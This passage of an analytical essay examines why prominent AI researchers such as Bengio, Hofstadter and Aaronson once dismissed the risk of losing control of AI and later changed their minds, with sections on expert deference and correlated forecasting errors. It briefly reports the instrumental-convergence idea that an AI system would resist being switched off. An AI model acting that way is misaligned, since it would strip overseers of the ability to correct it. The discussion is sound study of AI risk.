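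His earliest explanation for changing his mind was entirely about this kind of evidence. In a post from 5 April 2023, a week after he signed the pause letter, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion (quoted in Matuschak, 2023, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*). In the August essay he also uses Hinton's argument about how fast digital machines share knowledge, but he credits it to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May, after the pause letter.

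Bengio seems to have studied the problem of control in earnest only then. He writes in his essay that he began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that for a while he had hoped somebody would have an answer that would reassure him. He talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but they failed to convince him. He doesn't appear to have made a similar effort to find evidence against his earlier view.

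### "Hiding behind the belief"

Bengio gave his harshest account of himself in the interview with 80,000 Hours on 16 April 2026. The host, Rob Wiblin, said that Bengio had told the *New York Times* in 2019 that worries about loss of control were "ridiculous". Wiblin wasn't sure of the wording, and Bengio thought he had been talking about the *Terminator* films, but he did not use this as a defence. He said he used to say such things mainly because he was "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so far away that the benefits would come first.

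Bengio said he had been aware of the risk for more than a decade, had read Russell and some of the literature on AI safety, and had taught a student, David Krueger, who was very worried about it. "But remember, I was actively working on making AI smarter," he told 80,000 Hours. "And you want to feel good about your work." He added that money was not the reason. That is believable, since he turned down industry salaries for decades, but he did have some financial interest in the field. Takahashi noted in 2019 that he owned a start-up, Element AI.

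Bengio mentions the same forecast in all these accounts, but he describes its role differently. In April 2023 he presented it as a belief that events had overturned. In August he put it alongside "looking the other way". In the autumn he told Lovely that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". By 2026 he was describing the forecast as something to hide behind. Perhaps he has become more honest with himself. He may also be interpreting his own past through a theory he now applies to others, since he told 80,000 Hours that the same wish to feel good about one's work misleads people in companies and universities.

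Wiblin raised the fair objection that sceptics have their own explanations of this kind. They say that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction, or want to believe that their safety research is important, and Wiblin finds this neither credible nor persuasive when they say it about him. Bengio agreed that he had to answer opponents' arguments one by one. His theory could also be applied to his present views. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of research he was leading at LawZero, his AI safety nonprofit. A researcher who feels hopeful because of his own research is in the position that Bengio says misled him before. However, in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), he attributes his confidence mostly to some eight months of mathematical work, which he planned to publish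 and which others could then check.

Bengio says he stopped looking away from the risk because of his love for his family. In the TED talk he describes playing with his grandson Clarence in January 2023, the boy with some old toys and Bengio with ChatGPT, and realising that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated. He told 80,000 Hours that, for most people, reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes them the wrong way, and that they need another emotion to counter it. For him, he said, that emotion was love of his children, and after ChatGPT he couldn't have lived with himself if he had done nothing.

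But he had children throughout the 2010s, when he was not worried, so love for them can't by itself explain why he changed his mind in 2023. His grandson was born around the end of 2021, and ChatGPT came out later. Love for his family better explains what Bengio did with his new forecast than how he reached it. It could have stopped him from finding another comforting argument, as he had after reading Russell. He admits he doesn't know why it works for some people and not for others.

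### The Montreal emails

Krueger joined Bengio's group in 2013 for a master's degree, already worried that AI could wipe out humanity, and some of his labmates thought he was crazy. In recollections published in 2026, he says that after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bengio attributed the alarming press coverage to people reading too much science fiction. By his account, Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the concern down, then sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter, published in January 2015.

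Krueger wrote back that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. People in the lab were also arguing about the subject in person around that time, and Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent. Presumably Bengio meant that size alone doesn't produce intelligence. That was reasonable as a point about whales but has turned out to be a poor guide to neural networks. In 2024 Bengio told ACM that scale had been the most important factor in the success of language models.

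These are Krueger's memories, more than a decade old, of an argument in which he opposed Bengio and now feels vindicated. He may have remembered the remark about whales because it was the weakest thing Bengio said. But he also reproduces an email from the time, which opened his side of the debate. He sent it to Bengio's mailing list about four years before Bengio read Russell's book. It quotes a passage on instrumental convergence from the research agenda that accompanied the open letter, including the point that an AI system would resist attempts to switch it off.

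### Bengio's interviews from 2016 to 2019

Bengio's public remarks fit Krueger's description fairly well. In January 2016 he told Knight that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress researchers had made. He said machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. When Knight asked about the idea that AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control, Bengio replied, "It's not how AI is built these days," and said that a machine learned slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways.

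That was true in 2016, but Knight had asked what AI could become. Bengio's answer to Ford in 2018 had the same weakness, because he used current methods to dismiss a concern about the future. He said that he was not concerned about superintelligence, that such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and that he considered them science fiction. He also said that things might be different in a few decades and that he had no idea. In April 2026, when 80,000 Hours asked what AI companies should stop doing, he said that they should not design the next generation of AI using AI they couldn't trust. He called doing so a crazy and dangerous bet.

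Elsewhere in the interview with Ford, Bengio said progress had often surprised him. He had not expected the breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision, translation or the game of Go. In 2014 his own laboratory built a system that could write captions for images, and he said that a year earlier he would not have believed it possible so soon. All these advances came sooner than he expected, which was a reason to expect future ones sooner too, but he told Ford that it was useless to guess a date because "we have no clue". In fairness to him, people remember the breakthroughs that surprised them more easily than the ones that never came.

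Between those two interviews he seemed to change his mind. In January 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute. When Conn (2017) asked him about it in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he agreed that he had not thought about AI safety as much before, called Russell's proposals "pretty inspiring", and explained why he had signed the principles that came out of the meeting. That July Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal laboratory for technical research on potential risks from advanced AI, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators.

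People who followed the subject took this to mean that Bengio had changed his mind. In an online discussion of the grant, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier and credited the conference with the change. Another partly credited Krueger, who ran meetings on AI safety at the laboratory. Yet the following year Bengio told Ford that he was not concerned. Evidently he had come to respect the research without believing in the danger. Krueger also remembers a shift of this kind, from calling the idea nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study while everyone else dealt with more urgent problems.

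### Where his memory is too harsh

Bengio told Lovely that if someone had asked him ten years earlier, or maybe even five, whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". But at the 2017 conference, more than six years before he spoke to Lovely, he had already objected to one of the principles for assuming something close to that. The principle was that developers should design highly autonomous AI so that its goals "can be assured to align with human values". Bengio told Conn that "assured" was maybe too strong, because perfect alignment might not be possible.

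He is also too hard on himself about misuse. In his essay he says he looked the other way from "misuse and catastrophic outcomes", but in 2016 he told Knight that misuse worried him more than computers taking over. He talked about military AI at the 2017 conference, about killer robots and political advertising in 2018, and in 2019 about threats to democracy, which he called the biggest risk. He may mean that he ignored catastrophic misuse, such as terrorists getting help from AI. He did not include loss of control in his lists of worries in 2018 and 2019.

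Bengio also remembers his old timeline for human-level AI as longer than the one he gave at the time. In 2018 he refused to give a date and ruled out only the next few years. In 2019 he said ten to 100 years. In 2023 he recalled it as "decades to centuries" in the essay and accepted Lovely's summary of 20 to 100 years. The change is small, but only the later versions rule out human-level AI within ten or fifteen years, and confidence that the danger was remote would have been a much better reason to ignore it than uncertainty about the date.

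Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to what Krueger was saying. He must have meant that he never studied it closely enough to find out whether his own answers were any good, because he had clearly noticed it. He had argued about it on the radio and in 11 emails, signed a set of principles that dealt with it, accepted money to research it and read a book about it. In 2017, about two years after the email debate, he told Conn that he had not really known the AI safety community before.

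Bengio differs from Hinton, who conceded in 2015 that people would probably not be able to control something smarter than themselves, and kept working anyway. Bengio told interviewers that the scenario was unrealistic. He seems to have formed his own opinion about how far AI had to go, and to have revised it when the evidence changed, but he gave the question of control much less thought. It is harder to establish whether he avoided that question because the answer might have been unwelcome, since the main evidence is his own account, given years later. Bengio's side of the debate with Krueger would show how carefully he was thinking about control in 2015, but Krueger quotes only one email, which Krueger wrote himself.

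## Other researchers who explained a change of mind

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Douglas Hofstadter and Scott Aaronson did not help invent the technology that came to alarm them. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who made his name with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book on how minds arise from matter. Aaronson is a quantum computing theorist who gave up AI as a graduate student and came back to it in 2022. Both have explained where they think they went wrong, and both said enough earlier that their explanations can be compared with their past statements.

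### A network without loops

Hofstadter explained his change of mind in a podcast interview posted in June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He had always believed that machines could in principle rival human intelligence. But the computers of his youth were so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and getting such a system to behave fluidly seemed "infinitely far away". He thought it would take hundreds of years for anything to come close to a human mind, so he didn't worry about it.

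By 2023 he was torn between five years, 20 years and having no idea. He told the interviewer that he thought about it every day and hated it. He feared that the machines would destroy humanity, which he called conceivable, but he seemed surer that they would eclipse it and become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

Douglas Hofstadter was astonished that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only forward through the layers. He would never have thought that such a network could produce deep thinking. This was especially awkward for him because his book *I Am a Strange Loop* explains the self as the product of a system that loops back on itself. He concluded that he had been naive, and that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

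He may have conceded too much. Readers of the transcript pointed out that a language model does have a loop. It produces a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs the longer text through the network to get the next word. Signals travel one way within each run, but each run's output becomes part of the next run's input. So language models don't show that a machine can think without loops. His forecast was still wrong, because it was about when machines would manage such things, however they did it.

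### Already terrified in 2014

Hofstadter's change of mind seems to have been more gradual than the interview may suggest, since he said that some systems had given him pause about 20 years before. *Artificial Intelligence*, by his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell (2019), opens with a meeting in May 2014 at which he addressed about 20 Google engineers. "I am terrified," he told them. "Terrified."

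Two programs did the most to undermine Hofstadter's earlier views about AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and psychologist, had persuaded him that experts win by recognising patterns, and that a program that only searched through moves could never match this. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mostly by searching through moves. The other program, EMI, composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter had a pianist play it at the Eastman School of Music alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the faculty thought the program's piece was the real one.

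Neither defeat made Hofstadter give up the whole theory. In an essay on EMI published in 2002, he wrote that Deep Blue had only shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realised. He also admitted that he had "always run on faith" that real artificial intelligence would need a machine about as complex as a brain. Bengio did something similar on a smaller scale when he went looking for ChatGPT's failures. Language was harder for Hofstadter to dismiss as a special case than chess had been. He has long argued that thinking means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. In July 2023 he told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that AI was now doing this all the time, though two years earlier it could not do it reliably.

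Mitchell thinks Hofstadter's fear in 2014 was of a different kind. On her reading, he was afraid that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks", rather than that machines would become too clever or malicious. That is certainly part of it, but he also told her that computers might become smarter than people before anyone noticed, and that "we will be superseded". He was frightened even though he was very sceptical of the timescale. He can't have neglected the question, since he had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000.

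Anyone who read only his published criticism would have missed his dread of future AI programs. That dread was compatible with thinking the current ones were shallow. He attacked deep learning energetically, up to and including GPT-3, and many readers treated him as an authority on its limits.

The engineers who heard the speech looked mystified, even embarrassed. Several of them expected human-level AI within 30 years, partly because of Google's own work on deep learning, but according to Mitchell this didn't terrify them at all. In 2015, Hinton put AI at least 55 years away. If people who expected it within 30 years were just as relaxed, a long timeline can't be the only reason researchers weren't worried. Mitchell had thought human-level AI was more than a century off. Hearing people she respected disagree forced her to re-examine that view, though she did not come to share Hofstadter's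 alarm.

### Aaronson and the missing research programme

Aaronson had known the people most worried about AI almost from the beginning. He started a blog in 2005, and many of its readers also read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Aaronson told Filan (2023), the host of a podcast on AI safety, that he used to neither fully endorse nor dismiss this view. He saw no reason why the human brain should be the limit of intelligence, but he kept his distance from the subject because he couldn't see how anyone could make progress on it.

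Aaronson argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had the theory for decades before it had interesting machines. Deep learning has very little theory but enormous amounts of data. AI safety had neither, and its reasoning about what an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would do reminded him of theology. Once GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E existed, people could test what made such systems safer. When OpenAI invited him in 2022 to spend a year on the foundations of AI safety, he accepted. By then, he said, he and Yudkowsky had switched positions, since Yudkowsky had begun to despair of the research just as Aaronson was finding it interesting.

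This explanation fits what Aaronson wrote at the time. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he gave five reasons for not devoting his life to the prospect of superhuman AI. The first was that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that they would have to settle beforehand. Another was that some clever people were already thinking about it, so others had less need to, which is roughly how Bengio felt about AI safety. Aaronson also recalled that at 12 he had tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, and had got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

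But Aaronson was mostly denying that paradise was near, after Kurzweil's book promised eternal life by about 2045. His post is hardly about danger, and he even wrote that if witty and original machines made humans obsolete, he would salute them. In the comments, Yudkowsky cited his own paper on the risks and told Aaronson that he was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was far off.

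Fifteen years later Aaronson made nearly the same diagnosis. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky he had said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and that AI might plausibly take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he writes that he took this for radical uncertainty. In practice he had demanded proof from those who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay as they were. Someone who really is uncertain about the exponent, and spreads their belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10 years to 10,000, gives AI a one-in-three chance of arriving in 10 to 100 years. That person should have thought it quite likely that AI would arrive within a century.

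Aaronson defends his younger self on other points. He notes that most AI experts also missed what was coming, and that Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary key to intelligence, not that existing networks would keep improving as they grew. Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have let him predict this. That is a fair defence of his failure to forecast the boom, but he could have treated an early date as possible without forecasting one.

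In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), Aaronson wrote that his views on AI risk had evolved because known methods had worked spectacularly well, above all at Go. He still ranked authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war as more urgent, but no longer put AI far behind them. He added that many of the AI researchers he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying", so their opinions played some part in his change of mind, or at least in how he justified it.

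### "I followed the lead"

Aaronson attributes his original mistake partly to his colleagues. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he writes that around 2008 he "followed the lead" of most of his computer science colleagues, who considered the worries "comically premature". None of the others who changed their minds says as plainly that they deferred to other researchers.

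He hadn't said it in 2008, when he introduced his view, with some irony, as one that many in "the nerd community" would find bizarre. That made him sound like a dissenter, and perhaps he was one among the readers of his blog, while agreeing with his computer science colleagues.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson wondered whether he was too much of an academic conformist to endorse anything that sounded weird. He doubted it, because he had publicly said things far more likely to get him into trouble. That counts against reputational herding in his case, but it doesn't rule out an information cascade, since someone can say what they think without fear and still assume that the specialists know best.

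His own account includes a good example of this. In 2014 he thought that someone could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, supposed they had some good reason he didn't know, and set the idea aside. It was close to what later produced ChatGPT. The idea was only about what AI could do, but his forecast of the danger depended on that.

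Half in jest, he has estimated the chance of AI doom from other people's opinions. His rationalist friends would think 50 percent reasonable and his other friends perhaps 0.1 percent, so he took the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.001), or about 2 percent, noting that both groups could then sneer at him equally.

Aaronson stands by one part of his old position. A commenter on the 2025 post argued that people who had worried about AI ten years early achieved nothing of significance, because useful safety research requires having an AI to study. Aaronson agreed. In 2008 he used to ask what exactly Yudkowsky's circle wanted him to do, and he thinks it was a good question. The lack of an AI to study is a good reason for a quantum theorist to have worked on something else, but a poor reason to find the danger comical. It also became a weaker reason for inaction once deep learning took off, since the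 experiment with the misplaced coin needed only a simple game-playing agent, not a language model.

### Surprised, but not converted

At the end of his December 2023 post, Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. Several computer scientists answered, including the machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin, who had not foreseen it. He wrote that in 2010 he and his colleagues believed they understood learning theory, the mathematics of what a machine can learn from data, and that it seemed to rule out such progress with any method in sight. New methods might have taken 100 years, or 1,000. He now thinks they overestimated both their theory and the complexity of the human brain. This is a clear case of correlated error, because everyone who trusted the theory would have made the same bad forecast. Belkin didn't say whether he had become worried about AI.

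Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, thought Kurzweil's methods were flimsy but his forecasting record was better than Norvig's own. Norvig was gradually moving toward Kurzweil's views. In 2010, 2016 and 2019, Ernie Davis, another AI researcher, failed to foresee the AI boom. Even so, he put the chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1 percent, though he warned that his predictions weren't worth much.

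David Krueger, the student who argued with Bengio by email, has no change of mind to explain because he worried about AI even when he thought it was far off. He recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that until he heard about deep learning, he did not expect "Real AI" in his lifetime, but he still feared that it would replace people when it came.

Other researchers have described their concern about the risk without saying that they once dismissed it or explaining why anyone did. Roger Grosse, who works on neural networks at the University of Toronto, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* that machines smarter than people seem likely within decades and that preparing well in advance is the only hope. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk but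 needed several months.

### The reasons compared

The table compares the four converts with Belkin, whose answers concern only the forecast. "No" means that the person did not give that reason, though it may still have influenced them.

| Reason given | Hinton | Bengio | Hofstadter | Aaronson | Belkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise at language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
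| Had not studied the question | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Found the thought unwelcome | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relied on colleagues' view | No | No | No | Yes, in 2025 | No |
| Saw nothing useful to do | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Everyone gives the first two reasons, which amount to the same one. They all thought the machines were far away, then saw language models do something they had expected to take much longer. The "partly" entries are judgement calls. Bengio admits he did not pay much attention to Krueger, and Aaronson admits he should have considered an early date more seriously, but both had read and argued about the subject. Hofstadter plainly hated the thought of intelligent machines, but he doesn't say this kept him from believing in them. In 2014 it seems to have made him take more seriously a forecast that he doubted.

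Only Bengio says that he avoided an unwelcome thought, and only Aaronson says that he followed his colleagues. Outsiders seem to find it easier to admit that they followed others. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls assuming that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing big joint statements about it, as climate scientists do, so he took their silence as evidence that it wasn't. Some of those computer scientists, like Aaronson, may also have been taking one another's silence as evidence.

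Four people are too few to support percentages, and they are not a representative sample, because they all changed their minds and then chose to explain why, which most researchers have not done. Suppose that 100 researchers had dismissed the risk and later changed their minds, 20 because they had misjudged the date and 80 because they had been following their colleagues. Misjudging the date is easier to admit than following colleagues into a view and then out of it, so suppose also that half of the first group publish an explanation, but only one in 40 of the second group do. That would produce ten accounts from the first group and two from the second. A reader would conclude that five in six of the researchers had misjudged the date, when only one in five had.

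The four were also eminent and secure, so they had less reason than a junior researcher to fear losing a job or a grant. They explained themselves mostly in 2023 or later, so they were almost certain to mention language models. Their accounts are not wholly independent, either. In his June 2023 interview, Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton had said that part of him regretted his life's work, although Hofstadter had by then been afraid for at least nine years.

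LeCun is the closest comparison among researchers who didn't change their minds. He gave Bengio the image of hills behind hills, and he saw the same chatbots in 2023, but in AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* he still denied that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter. That objection doesn't depend on when the machines arrive, so a shorter timeline gave him no reason to drop it.

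## The view that researchers judged the evidence for themselves

Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. The simplest explanation is that they knew the technology best. They saw every day how little their systems could do, concluded that human-level AI was a long way off, and dismissed the risk. When the systems improved, some of them changed their minds. If this explanation is complete, their dismissal was an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong.

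### What the builders saw

Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used his own machines as evidence in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought the Roomba perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot. It could cope with rearranged furniture, avoid stairs, and circle over a dirty patch until the dirt was gone. But it didn't know that people or houses exist, and it treated a person in its path like any other obstacle, whereas even sheep know that humans are special. A malevolent AI would have to understand the world and outwit people, and Brooks expected that to take "most likely, centuries".

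A 2017 essay by Brooks could also explain why outsiders were more impressed by AI than its builders were. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. Brooks pointed out that image-labelling software could produce the same caption without this knowledge. Outsiders assumed the software had all the knowledge a human would need to write the caption, but the engineers knew it didn't. Brooks was right about the software of 2017, though by 2023 a chatbot could answer both questions about Frisbees.

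Other senior researchers also thought AI was far away. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that most computer scientists saw no reason why AI shouldn't arrive within a million years, but that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like it within five to ten. The disagreement, he said, was about the rate of progress. He admitted he might be wrong, but added, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." Decades earlier, he had considered the philosophical questions in a brief paper and decided that they were too remote to think about productively.

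In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng said that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which each training example is labeled with the right answer, and that the scarcity of such data was a bottleneck. He hoped for a breakthrough in methods that didn't need labels, but said nobody could predict when it would come. Language models later avoided this bottleneck because they learn from ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label.

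These researchers gave different technical reasons, which is some evidence that they were thinking for themselves. Brooks stressed understanding and dexterity, Ng stressed labelled data, and Bengio said in a 2016 interview, excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that researchers were "missing something big" about how humans and animals learn. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter later changed their minds in a way that also fits this view. Each had thought a different ability was difficult, and each changed his forecast when machines seemed to have it.

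Building a system mainly teaches researchers how good it is now. A forecast also depends on how fast the technology is improving and how much remains to be done. The researchers were more confident about those questions than their knowledge justified.

### The pioneers' record of dissent

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had defended neural networks for decades, so they were unlikely to drop a worry just because colleagues laughed at it. They also had more faith in neural networks than almost anyone. So if they thought human-level AI was far away, as Hinton did in 2015, their opinion was better evidence than the same opinion from someone who had never believed in the method.

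However, these researchers had defied their field on the subject they knew best. None of them specialized in loss of control, and even a stubborn person can defer to others on an unfamiliar subject. Aaronson, who has never been shy of controversy, says he deferred to others on the risk from AI.

Most other AI researchers ignored neural networks for decades and then took them up within a few years of 2012. They may each have weighed the new results separately, but the episode doesn't suggest that independent judgment was common in the field.

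### The missing premise

The danger from AI can deserve attention now even if the machines are many years away. Russell defended this view against the argument from distant timelines in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article from October 2019. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

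The argument therefore needs a further premise, either that preparation is quick or that a warning will come early enough. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over Bengio's 2019 range of ten to 100 years, and learning to control such machines takes 30 years. If researchers start at once, there is a 20 in 90 chance, or 22 percent, that the machines arrive before they finish. If they wait ten years, the chance rises to 33 percent. But if the work takes only five years, they can wait five years without risk. The timeline is the same in each case, so researchers can't decide whether to wait from the timeline alone.

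Bostrom feared that learning to control AI would take longer than building it. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to protect them. They go looking for an owl egg and put off studying how to tame owls until they have found one.

People who worried about the risk often had long timelines themselves, so two researchers could agree about when superintelligence would arrive and still disagree about whether to start work on the risk. When Etzioni polled AI researchers in 2016 about the arrival date, Russell answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

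Russell also thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was bad. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He suggested instead comparing AI to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

### "Ample time"

Some people who dismissed the risk did supply the missing premise. "We will not suddenly be surprised," Brooks wrote in 2017. He argued that people would have time to adapt, because less intelligent but belligerent machines would come before any evil superintelligence, and merely grumpy ones would come before those.

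In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni made this idea more testable by naming four "canaries", or warning signs: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and an assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Once one of these appeared, he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, which reproduces the article, a critic objected that Etzioni had given no reason to expect ample time. Etzioni had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", which suggests that there might not be much.

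ChatGPT arguably met the condition for Etzioni's fourth canary less than three years later. This partly supports Etzioni, because a warning came and Hinton and Bengio acted on it. Whether it came early enough depends on how long preparation takes.

A warning is also useless if nobody recognises it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least 20 more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that captioned photographs. When Khatchadourian asked him about it, Poggio said the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He may have been right, and Brooks's Frisbee example supports him. But researchers can nearly always find some way in which a new system falls short, as Bengio did when he looked for ChatGPT's failures. If they do that every time, they will never conclude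 that a warning sign has appeared.

Brooks's essay has a related problem. He wrote that deep learning's success had been 30 years in the making and that nobody saw it coming, yet he was confident that superintelligence would not take people by surprise. He could fairly answer that a jump in image recognition is much smaller than the arrival of a superintelligence. Still, experts had failed to foresee a large advance in their own field.

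### "The sex of angels"

Another reply was that nobody could prepare yet. Ng told Splinter that evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". LeCun said in the 2019 Facebook debate that until somebody had the beginnings of a design, they were "arguing about the sex of angels" (*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*). He still held this view in June 2023, when he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

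If this is right, it answers Russell, because starting early doesn't help when nobody knows what to do. It was at least partly right in 2015. But the turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from their failures. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that airliners took decades of fine tuning to become so safe, and the magazine added a note about the trial and error involved. Engineers can study the wreckage of an airliner and build a better one, but there would be no second attempt after a permanent loss of control. According to Taylor, LeCun answered that the AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

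Besides thinking preparation premature, LeCun thought it would be easy. He argued in the 2019 debate that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If problems appeared, developers could change the objective, as Facebook had when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that this example proved his own point, because Facebook had given a powerful system the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook was able to correct the mistake. Their underlying disagreement was over whether people would always get the chance to correct such mistakes.

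LeCun's view can't have depended on human-level AI being far off. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he said it could arrive within 5 to 10 years and still expected future systems to be safe by design. Bengio thought in 2019 that such machines might be a century away, but he told LeCun in the Facebook debate that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

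The dismissers also pointed out that attention is limited. Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to put resources into fighting "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for lost jobs. According to Fortune (2016), he said at the conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. That is a sensible choice for one researcher with other work to do, but if every able researcher makes it, the field neglects a problem that many of its members think somebody should study.

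### Why ten experts may count as two

AI researchers could each have judged the risk alone and still made correlated errors, which would make their agreement weak evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of experts whose errors are correlated provides only as much information as a smaller group whose errors are independent.

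Let each of n experts estimate some quantity, such as the number of years until human-level AI, and let the typical size of their errors be the same. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n, because the errors partly cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less, and the variance becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent experts who would do equally well is therefore

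n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Asking more people adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when the correlation r is 0.5.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
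| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the earlier example, ten independent verdicts of "no serious danger" multiplied the odds of safety by about 4,800. If those ten verdicts were worth only 1.8 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by less than five. The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, but the evidence is much weaker either way.

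A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who each forecast its annual advertising page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Studies of experts in sport, economics and medicine found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so the correlations between their errors may be lower than these correlations between their opinions.

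AI researchers in the 2010s shared most of the conditions that make experts' errors correlate. They had similar training, read the same papers and watched the same systems fail. Belkin and his colleagues trusted the same learning theory, and Hinton says everyone underestimated how much faster computers would become. A researcher could have thought carefully about all this and still added little to what the others had said. The researchers who changed their minds in 2023 had the same problem, because they were all reacting to the same few chatbots.

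Even strong agreement among experts is a poor sign of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert forecasts on questions whose answers later became known, and found that a panel's agreement did not predict how well it performed.

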